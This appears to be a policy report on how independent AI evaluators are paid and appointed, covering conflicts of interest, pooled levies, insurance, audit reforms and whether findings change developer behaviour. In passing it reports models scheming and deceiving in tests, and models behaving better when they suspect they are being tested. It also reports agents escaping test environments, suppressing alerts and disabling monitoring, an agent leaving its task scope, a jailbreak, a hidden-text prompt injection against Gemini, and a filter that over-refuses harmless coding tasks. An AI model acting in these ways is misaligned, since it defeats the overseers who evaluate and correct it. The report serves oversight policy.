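A company that has the answers to a test could train its model on them, or tune it to the style of the problems without meaning to cheat. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. The 50 problems with hidden solutions make cheating harder, but OpenAI still has an advantage over its competitors because its mathematicians can study the problems and try to solve them.

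Epoch hadn't checked the 25% score for o3 when OpenAI announced it. In April 2025, Epoch tested the released version of o3 and published a score of about 10%. The lower score doesn't prove that the first was false, because the released model was different, OpenAI may have used more computing power, and the set of problems had changed. But an evaluator determined to please OpenAI, its funder, would probably not have published a score less than half as high as the one OpenAI announced.

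FrontierMath is therefore better evidence of a disclosure problem than of a biased result. For about six weeks, mathematicians, journalists and OpenAI's rivals judged the benchmark without knowing who had paid for it. An undisclosed sponsor would matter more for a report on whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, because few people would be hurt if a model's score on a math benchmark were too high.

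### Side businesses and shares

An evaluator that charges a company little or nothing for an evaluation may still depend on it for much larger income from other work. Short and colleagues cite earlier research that found private auditors were more lax when they had lucrative opportunities to sell other services. In the model, selling the client $1 million of software a year, all of it treated as profit, tripled the cost of honesty without changing the audit fee.

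Anthropic, for example, pays Accenture's Faculty staff to test its safeguards. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group to help large companies adopt Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use it. Accenture could make much more from this partnership than from testing safeguards. A report that put customers off Claude would hurt Accenture's own sales, even if Anthropic never complained. Nothing public suggests that this has affected Faculty's testing, but readers of any Faculty report should know about the partnership.

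Small evaluators have a similar problem when they build tools as well as test models. A company that sells its testing software to three developers has a reason to soften its criticism of all three. But it may also understand their systems better because its software runs inside them, and banning these sales outright could lose that understanding. Goodfire's work for OpenAI's researchers raises the same difficulty.

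A monitor's ownership can create a conflict of interest separate from its fees. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, looked at two investment companies, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, that together owned about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Compared with S&P, Moody's gave more favourable ratings to bonds from companies in which the two had important investments. The difference grew with the size and length of the investment. Both agencies charged issuers, so the fee alone can't explain the difference.

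For AI evaluators, the more common worry is probably shares held by staff. AI companies often pay partly in shares, which former employees may keep when they become evaluators. Suppose an evaluator still has $2 million of shares in the developer she is assessing. If a harsh report reduced their value by 5%, she would lose $100,000, whereas a lost contract would mainly hurt her employer. Shares in a rival developer would instead tempt her to be too harsh.

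An evaluator who owns shares in the developer she is assessing may not be able to sell them quickly if the company is private. Her employer would then be safer keeping her off that assessment, but in a team of six she might be the only person who understands the training system. Her shares in her own firm also matter if a developer might buy the firm, as OpenAI reportedly tried to do with Goodfire. Outsiders mostly can't tell which evaluators own shares in which companies, and there is no publicly documented case of shares changing an AI evaluator's conclusions.

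### How to measure the bias among AI monitors

No published study appears to have measured whether being paid by the company biases AI monitors. Evidence from other industries makes some bias likely, but the findings range from an 8% drop in reported violations to auditors filing largely fictional readings. Nobody knows where AI evaluation falls in that range, and finding out would take a trial.

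Researchers could adapt the trial in Gujarat. They would build models with planted faults of known seriousness and recruit 30 evaluation organisations to assess eight systems each. For half of the assessments, chosen at random, a mock developer would hire and pay the evaluator and decide who got the next paid contract. For the other half, the researchers would assign the evaluator and pay the same fee from a central fund. They would then count how often evaluators reported the planted fault and called it serious. Keeping the fee the same would separate the effect of who pays from the effect of the fee's size, which Duflo and colleagues couldn't do.

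That would give 120 assessments under each arrangement. If evaluators reported 70% of the faults when the fund paid and 50% when the developer paid, the trial would have a better than 80% chance of detecting the difference, provided the assessments were reasonably independent. Detecting an effect as small as the one in the factory audits would take about 1,100 assessments under each arrangement, far more than a few dozen organisations could manage. AI agents couldn't replace human evaluators in this trial, as they could in a trial of access, because the researchers would be studying how people respond to money.

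Evaluators would also know that they were in a trial, and would probably behave better than usual. To reduce this problem, researchers could take the evidence from real assessments, some paid for by the developer and some not, and give it to a second team that didn't know who had paid. If the second team consistently judged the faults more serious than the original evaluators had, and the gap was wider for the assessments developers had paid for, payment would be a likely cause. Developers would have to let the second team see the confidential evidence. Even then, the team could only detect findings that the original evaluators had softened, and would miss any faults they had chosen not to look for.

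## Other ways to pay and appoint monitors

If a consumer regulator chooses the evaluator for the furniture retailer's chatbot and bills the retailer, the retailer can't replace an evaluator whose report it dislikes. If a charity pays instead but the retailer chooses the evaluator, the retailer can still pick the most lenient of five candidates and decline to reappoint her the next year.

Paying a monitor and appointing one are separate choices. In OpenAI's November pilots, METR and Transluce take no fee but OpenAI selected them, which resembles the charity case. Anthropic chose Accenture and pays it. No leading developer appears to have paid for an inside monitor that someone else picked, although other industries have tried this.

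Each alternative changes a different part of an evaluator's incentive to soften a report:

| Option | What it changes for the evaluator | Where it has a record | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry levy or pooled fund | The company no longer controls her income | Inspection of American company auditors | Companies underpay, or gain control of the fund |
| Assignment at random or by a regulator | A harsh report no longer costs her the client | The Gujarat trial; reviews of British financial firms | She lacks the right skills, or the company obstructs her |
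| Fixed fees with repeat checks | The fee covers proper work, and leniency is more likely to come to light | The Gujarat trial | Experts disagree about the right answer, so a repeat check settles little |
| Philanthropy | She has no paying client to lose | METR | Donors have interests of their own, or stop giving |
| Government budget | Her income comes from the state | Britain's AI Security Institute | Ministers cut or redirect the work |
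| Payment by insurers or customers | Her client loses money if she misses a fault | Steam boilers; Vals AI | Her client ignores harm to other people |
| Liability | Exposure costs her more | Company accounts; medical devices | Small firms can't pay the damages, or leave the market |

Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention. But they found little evidence on how well the alternatives work, and recommend research before anyone settles on one.

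### When somebody else appoints the monitor

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a bank to undergo a review by an outside expert, known as a "skilled person". Since 2013 the regulator has been able to hire the expert itself and recover the cost from the bank. An AI regulator could do the same with evaluators, and would need little money of its own.

The US Senate voted for a similar system for credit ratings in May 2010. Issuers of complex securities would still have paid for their first rating, but a board would have chosen the agency. Congress replaced the plan with a study in the final law, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never introduced it. One objection was that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to do it well. The board could have addressed this by giving more work to agencies whose ratings proved accurate, but it might have had to wait years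 for enough defaults to judge them.

AI evaluators specialise, so random assignment should draw only from those qualified for the particular job. A biosecurity group, for example, would be the wrong choice to inspect OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. With only two or three qualified groups, a company could often guess which would be chosen, but it still couldn't dismiss that group, which matters more than keeping the choice unpredictable.

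### A pooled fund

Writing in Tech Policy Press in July 2025, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed a common AI Assessment Fund, to which leading AI companies might each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. With capital spending of $19–100 billion per company, each contribution would be roughly $10–50 million. Koivula and Tlaie compared this to the average audit fee of a large American company.

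The fund would choose the assessors as well as pay them. An independent nonprofit, advised by industry and civil society, would run it and define who qualified as an assessor. Assessors would rotate between companies after a set period. They would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, provide the initial money, perhaps by expanding its existing fund for safety research.

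This would remove most of the temptation to please a client, but because the scheme is voluntary, a company that disliked the assessors could stop contributing. The companies could also influence the fund indirectly if their own association chose its managers. Koivula and Tlaie say assessors must have sufficient access, but the fund couldn't force a company to grant it.

Capital spending is also an awkward basis for the charge. A developer that rents its computers from Amazon or Microsoft mostly records the rent as a running cost, so it would contribute little while its supplier contributed more. Total spending on computing for AI would be a fairer basis, provided the developer and its supplier didn't both pay the charge on the same machines.

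The European Union has had trouble with a levy of this kind. It charges very large online platforms for the cost of supervising them, up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. Platforms that made a loss paid nothing, and Meta complained that the profitable ones had to make up the difference. In September 2025 an EU court annulled the fees for Meta and TikTok because the European Commission had set out its method in the wrong kind of legal act. A levy on profit would suit AI even less, because a developer that spends tens of billions of dollars on new models can report a loss and so pay nothing.

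Anthropic supports pooled funding in principle. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the company would pay Accenture directly because the work was urgent, but that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", a line also quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* traces this aim to the policy framework Anthropic published in June 2026.

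But "long-term" sets no deadline. Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill based on the June framework. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic propone una legge sulla sicurezza dell'AI*, the draft would let developers keep paying their own evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. So the bill is less ambitious about funding than the company's blog post.

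Anthropic could afford to contribute to a pool. It expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, as does Accenture. For each company, that averages at least $200 million a year, four times the most that Koivula and Tlaie expected any company to pay.

### METR's donors and Vals AI's investors

METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to a tax filing that CNBC cites. Over six months of 2026, donors committed about $71 million to it. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may spread their payments over several years, but METR clearly has much more funding than before. It plans to spend the money on risk assessments, incident investigations and tests of companies' monitoring systems, among other things.

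In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that such money is less independent than it looks. He maps connections between billionaires who invest in AI companies, the charities they fund, and the evaluators those charities support. People also move between all three. He asks how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators were called "Cleaner Futures". David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has also questioned METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

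The map can't show whether anyone used the connections it traces. The direction of any influence is also unclear. A donor with a stake in Anthropic might want METR to go easy on Anthropic, be hard on its rivals, or alarm the public so that governments impose rules that small competitors can't afford. METR's criticism of Anthropic's February report is some evidence against the first possibility.

But Bak-Coleman is right that appearances matter. The test in METR's own conflict policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. METR could help outsiders judge this by publishing its largest donors' holdings in AI companies next to their donations. Bak-Coleman expects some readers to reply that donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. This removes the donors' personal profit, but a charity that owns AI shares still has more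 to give away when they rise.

Vals AI is backed by investors, who put in $40 million in August 2026 and valued it at $400 million, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the law firm that advised it. Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation* reports that the company's revenue was eight times its total for 2025 and that its customer base had doubled.

According to Sacra's *Vals AI*, Vals publishes benchmarks, which give it the credibility to sell private evaluations to companies choosing a model. Like the retailer, these customers want accurate results for their own purposes, but they have little reason to pay for a study of whether a developer's internal agents are evading their monitors.

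Venture capital brings its own conflicts of interest. Andreessen Horowitz, which led the round, has invested in AI developers including xAI and Mistral, so a bad score from Vals could hurt another of the firm's investments. Nothing public suggests that the firm has interfered. *Investing in Vals* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), written for the firm, compares Vals to Moody's and S&P as an "independent scorekeeper". The comparison is awkward because S&P's grades rose when it began charging issuers.

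### Insurers and liability

Insurers have paid for safety inspections since the nineteenth century. Koivula and Tlaie recount that a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person, and that more than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. That association was the beginning of TÜV, now a group of large German inspection companies. An insurer wants an accurate inspection because it has to pay for the damage if the inspector misses a crack and the boiler explodes.

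Having insurers pay for monitoring works less well when an accident could cost far more than the policy covers. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $100 million, a catastrophe would do $10 billion of damage, and monitoring would cut the yearly chance of one from 2% to 1%. Monitoring would prevent an average of $100 million of damage a year, but it would save the insurer an average of only $1 million, so the insurer wouldn't pay more than that for it.

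Insurers also need records of past losses to set prices, and few exist for AI. Some insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle these requests quickly and to require developers that sell to government to carry explicit cover for AI risks. Two of the paper's many contributors worked for the AI Underwriting Company, which would benefit from this requirement. Insurance seems most promising for frequent, moderate losses, such as refunds a chatbot issues by mistake.

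Making evaluators liable gives them a direct reason to be careful. TÜV Rheinland was paid by PIP, a French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone, to certify its quality system. The scandal broke in 2010, and French appeal courts held TÜV Rheinland liable for negligence in 2021. A small AI evaluator might close before victims could get through a case that long. Capping damages and requiring evaluators to carry insurance would keep small ones in business while still making carelessness expensive.

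### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

After Enron's collapse, Congress let companies go on paying their auditors but put safeguards around the payment. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made these changes for companies listed in the United States:

- A committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor, instead of the managers who prepare the accounts.
- The auditor can't sell the client certain other services, such as bookkeeping or the design of financial software. It can still sell tax advice if the committee approves.
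- The partner in charge must hand over to a colleague after five years, though the firm can stay.
- A firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that audit for the firm within the past year.
- A new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects auditors and can fine or ban them. It visits firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the rest at least every three years.

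Listed companies pay most of the levy that funds the PCAOB, in proportion to their market value. The United States therefore already uses pooled industry money to inspect auditors, though not to pay for the audits themselves.

The best evidence that the act worked concerns the inspections. Some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect their auditors. Lamoreaux (2016) used this difference to compare foreign companies listed in the United States, and found that those whose auditors were open to inspection received more warnings that they might fail and more reports of weak financial controls. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) found that investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news once its auditor came under the inspection regime, which suggests that they trusted the numbers more. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the act,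 and that these auditors tended to do poorer work than those who stayed.

However, Cohen, Dey and Lys found in 2008 that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies manipulated their accounts less but relied more on changing their operations to reach profit targets, for instance by cutting research. In 2023, two decades after the act created it, the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits it inspected. The rate across all audits is probably lower, because the PCAOB picks many audits that look risky.

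Researchers also struggle to separate the act's effects from everything else that happened after Enron. The act applied to almost all listed companies at once and, in the same period, made executives personally certify their accounts. There is fairly good evidence for inspecting auditors, but much less on whether the service bans or partner rotation helped.

### Would the same safeguards work for AI?

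An AI company could easily copy the change in who hires the auditor by having independent directors choose its evaluators, instead of the managers who run its safety work. The directors would still want the company to do well, so this would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it.

A limit on income from one client is harder to apply. The international ethics code for accountants treats more than 15% of a firm's fees coming from one listed client as a warning sign, and normally requires the firm to drop that client after five such years. An evaluator would need at least seven clients of equal size to stay under 15%, and there may not be seven developers of the most capable models. The limit could work if evaluators also earned money from deployers or foundations. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, would have met the limit, because it got less than 1% of its revenue from Enron.

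Evaluators themselves have asked for a ban on selling other services. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the September letter, says they shouldn't have other significant business with a frontier developer or accept payment that depends on their findings. Accenture appears to fail the first condition because of its joint business selling Claude. The second condition offers limited protection because a fixed fee satisfies it, even if the evaluator knows she will lose the next contract if her report is harsh.

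Rotation stops evaluators from growing too close to a client, but on its own it may achieve little. Gujarat limited auditors to three years at a plant, and they still filed false readings. Changing the whole firm also loses what the old one had learned about the client. In 2003, large accounting firms told Congress's audit office that changing firms would raise the cost of a first-year audit by more than 20%, though they had an interest in keeping their clients. In AI, rotation would also expose each developer's secrets to more people. Replacing the team leader every few years while keeping the same evaluating organisation seems a reasonable compromise.

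Cooling-off periods are costly for individuals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* puts the median salary of American professors of philosophy, political science and economics at $80,000–124,000, and reports that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. An academic who evaluated Anthropic and then had to wait a year before joining it could lose well over $100,000. A fund could pay part of her salary during the wait. Cooling-off periods already have some support in the industry, since OpenAI included them in its November protocols, along with conflict disclosures.

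Disclosing shares is cheaper, but can backfire. In a 2005 experiment, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had advisers help other people guess the value of a jar of coins. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. An evaluator with a large stake in a developer should therefore not assess that developer. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic expects independent evaluators to hold none of its shares and take none of its funding. METR meets both conditions, but Accenture doesn't.

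A body that inspects auditors needs protection from the same conflicts of interest as the auditors. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, partly from people who had worked at the PCAOB or hoped to move from it to KPMG. They used the lists to improve the paperwork for those audits before the inspections. KPMG paid a $50 million fine in 2019. People would move between AI evaluators and their inspector at least as often as between audit firms and the PCAOB, because so few people have the necessary skills.

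### What a levy could buy

In a hypothetical example, six developers spend a total of $300 billion a year on computing for AI, and a law charges each of them 0.05% of its spending, which raises $150 million. The largest developer spends $100 billion and pays $50 million, while the smallest spends $10 billion and pays $5 million.

| Yearly spending by the fund | Cost |
|---|---|
| Four evaluation organisations with 50 staff each, at $500,000 per person including offices and security | $100 million |
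| Computing power for tests | $20 million |
| A separate team that repeats a fifth of the work | $20 million |
| Inspecting the evaluators and running the fund | $6 million |
| Grants to uninvited researchers | $4 million |
| Total | $150 million |

The fund assigns two organisations to each developer for three years, so each organisation covers three developers and each developer has about 33 people examining it. That is enough for several people to read a popular chatbot's flagged conversations every day while others study training and internal agents. The developer can't end an assignment early. Whether an organisation gets another assignment depends on how well its findings hold up in the repeat checks.

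If the levy were voluntary, the largest developer could respond to a harsh report by withholding its $50 million. The fund would lose a third of its income and might have to let go of 67 of its 200 evaluators, including some who had never examined that developer. A legal duty to pay would prevent this, and a reserve worth a year's spending would give the fund time to enforce that duty in court.

Hiring would probably be harder than raising the money. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI as of January 2026. The fund would need 200 evaluators, plus the team that repeats their work, so it would probably have to start with one or two organisations and spend much of its early income on training.

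## Whether monitoring changes what companies do

A levy could pay for 200 evaluators, but the public would gain little if developers didn't act on their findings. All four views of who should do the monitoring depend on somebody fixing the problem after a bad finding. Better audits in Gujarat led factories to pollute less, mainly because the regulator punished the dirtiest ones. For AI, the evidence is one good follow-up study, now several years old, and a few individual cases.

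### Face analysis before and after an audit

In 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, using 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs rarely made mistakes with lighter-skinned men, but two of them got the gender of about a third of darker-skinned women wrong. Gender Shades, the study they published in February 2018, named the companies.

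Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test that August and added two companies that the first audit hadn't covered:

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4% |
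| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months. Newspapers covered the bias as an industry-wide problem, so Amazon and Kairos had presumably heard about it too, but their products still did worse than those of the named companies. This suggests that being named matters more than general publicity.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they might have improved as much as IBM from a worse start. IBM's new version was also only 5.5 percentage points better than Kairos's, so most of the contrast comes from Microsoft and Megvii. The named companies knew what kind of photographs the test used and could have tuned their products to them. Because the researchers both measured and publicised the errors, the study can't show whether a private report would have had the same effect.

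Publicly naming a company doesn't always change what it does. When Raji and Buolamwini named Amazon in January 2019, it disputed their method. Amazon stopped selling its facial recognition technology to American police in June 2020, during nationwide protests against police violence.

### Four findings about language models

*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) collects audits that led to improvements, including Gender Shades and a review of the algorithm a Dutch agency used to look for fraud among students receiving grants. It also points out that most AI audits are internal, so the public doesn't always hear of them. The known cases are a biased sample, because companies like to announce the faults they fix but have no reason to mention private reports they ignore.

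The quickest documented fix came in 2025, after CAISI, the US government's testing body, found two unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a trick on the model itself could take control of that computer and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI probably deserves most of the credit, since no law or press coverage was pushing OpenAI to act. But OpenAI had invited the tests, and the repair was evidently easy.

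The changes Anthropic made to Claude Opus 4 are harder to credit to an outside monitor. Apollo Research tested an early version in 2025, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised Anthropic not to release it, even internally. Anthropic trained the model further before launch, but its own staff had seen similar behaviour, so it might have done this without Apollo.

In September 2025, the security company FireTail told Google that Google's Gemini model obeyed instructions written in characters invisible to the user, which a stranger could hide in a calendar invitation. Google declined to fix this, replying that it was a way of tricking people and not a security bug. FireTail sells protection against such attacks, so it had an interest in making the flaw sound serious, but several competing chatbots blocked the attack.

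Anthropic's most powerful public model, Claude Fable 5, went off the market for more than two weeks in June 2026 because of a finding by researchers at Amazon. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Redeployed*, a post by Baquir on a personal blog. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a filter to block requests like the researchers', but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that the filter also rejects harmless programming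 tasks more often.

Anthropic didn't think the finding was serious. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, it called the jailbreak narrow and said that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. It was therefore unlikely to withdraw the model without the order. Outsiders couldn't judge who was right, because the government had at first given even Anthropic only verbal evidence. Amazon is also a doubtful example of a third party, since it sells access to Claude through its cloud business and has invested billions in Anthropic.

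Companies also act on their own findings. According to ITPro, OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release its next Astra model because the agent hadn't stayed within the scope of its tasks. If an outside assessor had reported the same fault that week, the decision would have looked like a result of third-party monitoring.

### How an audit can reassure falsely

Suppose an evaluator confirms that a furniture retailer's chatbot follows the refund rules, and the retailer advertises the bot as "independently audited". The evaluator never tested whether the bot could safely change delivery addresses, but a manager who has read only the advertisement lets it do so without staff approval, which leaves customers less safe than if there had been no audit.

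Evaluations of frontier models are often narrow because evaluators have too little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about dangerous biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine Astra before its release. It narrowed its work to fit and then got only four days, NPR reports. The AEF-1 standard for evaluators suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice. SecureBio published these limits, but someone who learns only that it tested Astra would assume the testing was more thorough.

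An honest and competent evaluator can still pass a model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested. In 2025, Needham and colleagues showed language models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92, so the tests were far from realistic.

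Another 2025 study, by Apollo and OpenAI, found that recognising a test changes how models behave. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that somebody might be testing it. When the researchers altered that reasoning, models took fewer covert actions if they believed they were being tested and more if they believed they weren't. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the model thought it was being tested.

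If a model misbehaves at a rate $p$ in real use, recognises a share $r$ of tests, and behaves perfectly in those, the evaluator will measure a rate of

$$(1-r)\,p$$

If a model misbehaves 5% of the time in normal use but behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests, it would seem to misbehave only 1% of the time. Running more tests would make the 1% estimate more precise but no closer to 5%. An evaluator can reduce the error by building tests from real tasks, or by comparing test results with records of the model in use.

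If a company doesn't have to respond to a criticism, readers may take its silence to mean that it has dealt with the problem. The White House Accord doesn't require companies to act on what their auditors find.

Nobody seems to have measured how often AI audits mislead people. Conrad Stosz, who heads governance at Transluce and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that evaluation results are still among the best evidence the industry has about its models' safety. A report that states its limits prominently is probably better than no report, provided the company repeats those limits in its marketing.

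### Too few people to read the records

METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, while the developers it examines employ thousands. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, three researchers had six days on site. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If each took 30 seconds to read, reading them all would take about 580 hours, and three people working eight-hour days could read about a quarter of them in six days. That would leave no time for the agents' reasoning, which was far longer.

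Investigators therefore have AI agents do much of the reading. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later warned that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones.

An AI reader's omissions are harder to catch than its mistaken claims. If the reader has to cite the record behind every claim, a person can check each one in a minute or two. An omission leaves nothing to check, and it makes the company seem safer than it is. One remedy is to plant known cases among the records. If the reader finds 45 of 50 planted cases, its true detection rate is probably between 78% and 97%, at least for faults like the planted ones.

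The companies that receive the findings want similar checks. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes a study in which professional AI evaluators received the results of an audit carried out partly by agents. Before acting, they wanted to know what the audit had covered, how the agents had produced each finding, and whether the agents were still up to date. They also wanted to be able to repeat an attack after a fix to see if it still worked. One participant prioritized privacy, fairness and policy failures, however rare, because the company had a team that would escalate them. Even a well-meaning company may not act on a finding that no team is responsible for.

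### From publication to a court order

| What follows the finding | What it makes the company do | Likely speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Nothing, though it may lose customers | Days to months | The company can wait for the news to pass |
| Duty to respond | Fix the fault or explain why not | 14 days in the federal IVO bill; a month for online platforms in the EU | A poor explanation may be enough |
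| Suspension of an auditor's licence | Find another auditor | Months | The developer's model stays in use |
| Regulator's order | Change, restrict or withdraw the system | Hours, for Fable 5 | A mistaken order harms every user |
| Lawsuit | Hand over evidence, then obey a judgment or settlement | Years | The harm may continue in the meantime |

Suspending a licence is a limited threat to AI developers because the American proposals would license auditors, and no leading developer needs a licence to train or sell a model. To stop a dangerous model, a regulator would need the power to issue an order.

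A duty to respond is the easiest requirement to add to publication, and it works better with a deadline and a second test. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a proposal for companies that use AI to do their research, gives each audit one of six outcomes: pass, conditional pass, failure, unable to assess, appeal pending, or remediation verified. After a failure, the company would have to fix the problem by a set date and pause the release, even for internal use, of any system that depended on the failed work. If the company appealed, a separate team would audit the work again.

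Apollo has warned that it might not be able to answer its main questions about OpenAI's models. An official "unable to assess" label would be useful because it would make it harder to present such an assessment as a success. But the company would write the consequences of the label into its own safety framework, and could later weaken them.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court, along with up to 100 other defendants whom the state may name later.

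The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about how safely it tested its models. It also alleges that the testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. According to the state, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped their testing environment in the weeks before the attack, and answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

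Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies stonewalling. An OpenAI spokesman said the company had briefed the Attorney General's office several times and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) lists the steps OpenAI says it has taken since July, including strengthening safeguards and publishing independent reports.

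OpenAI told California that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to the state, this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. So a public body with legal powers learned something that invited investigators hadn't. But IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial.

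The state wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 violations and held both named defendants liable for each, the fines would total $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement that reached a customer. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson that were calculated in a similar way.

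Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could order better monitoring of agents, and that the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement could prevent both. IBTimes UK noted that no court had ruled on the claims. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* relays Bonta's newsletter of 22 November, in which he announced no further step.

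Lawsuits can also discourage the openness that monitoring depends on. Bonta's case draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, including its October report that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. In June, Florida's attorney general accused OpenAI of ignoring internal and external safety warnings (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). That accusation is unproven, but a company's lawyers could conclude from it that the company should act on warnings, or that it should commission fewer of them. Legislators could encourage companies to act on warnings by reducing penalties for faults they disclose and fix promptly, and by keeping full penalties for faults they hide.

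### A record that would show whether monitoring works

A public register of findings and responses would replace the collection of anecdotes. The entry for the retailer's chatbot might look like this:

| What the monitor records | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exact version | On 3 March, version 12 revealed customers' addresses in 8 of 200 attempts | Gives a starting point, which the face-analysis study lacked for Amazon |
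| Severity, set before the company replies | High | Stops either side from revising it later |
| Whether the company already knew | Yes, its own tests found the fault in February | Separates the monitor's effect from that of the company's tests |
| Other pressure | No press coverage or regulator's order until April | Separates it from publicity and law |
| Promise and deadline | A new filter by 17 March | Shows delays |
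| Repeat test by the monitor | 0 of 200 attempts on 20 March, and 5 of 200 with reworded messages | Shows whether the retailer fixed the fault or only the examples |
| Side effects | The bot now refuses 3% of ordinary delivery questions | Counts the cost of the fix |

The register would also have to include assessments that a monitor couldn't finish and findings that a company rejected. Dangerous details could stay out of the public version until the problem was fixed. A monitor would register each assessment before starting it, so that the company couldn't keep embarrassing ones off the list.

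Researchers could then test how much publicity adds. For faults of moderate severity, they would tell a random half of the companies that the finding will be published in 45 days, and the other half that it will be published in 180 days. If 70% of the first group and 50% of the second fixed the fault by day 45, about 90 findings in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Such a trial would be wrong for severe faults, which a monitor should report at once to everyone who can act on them.

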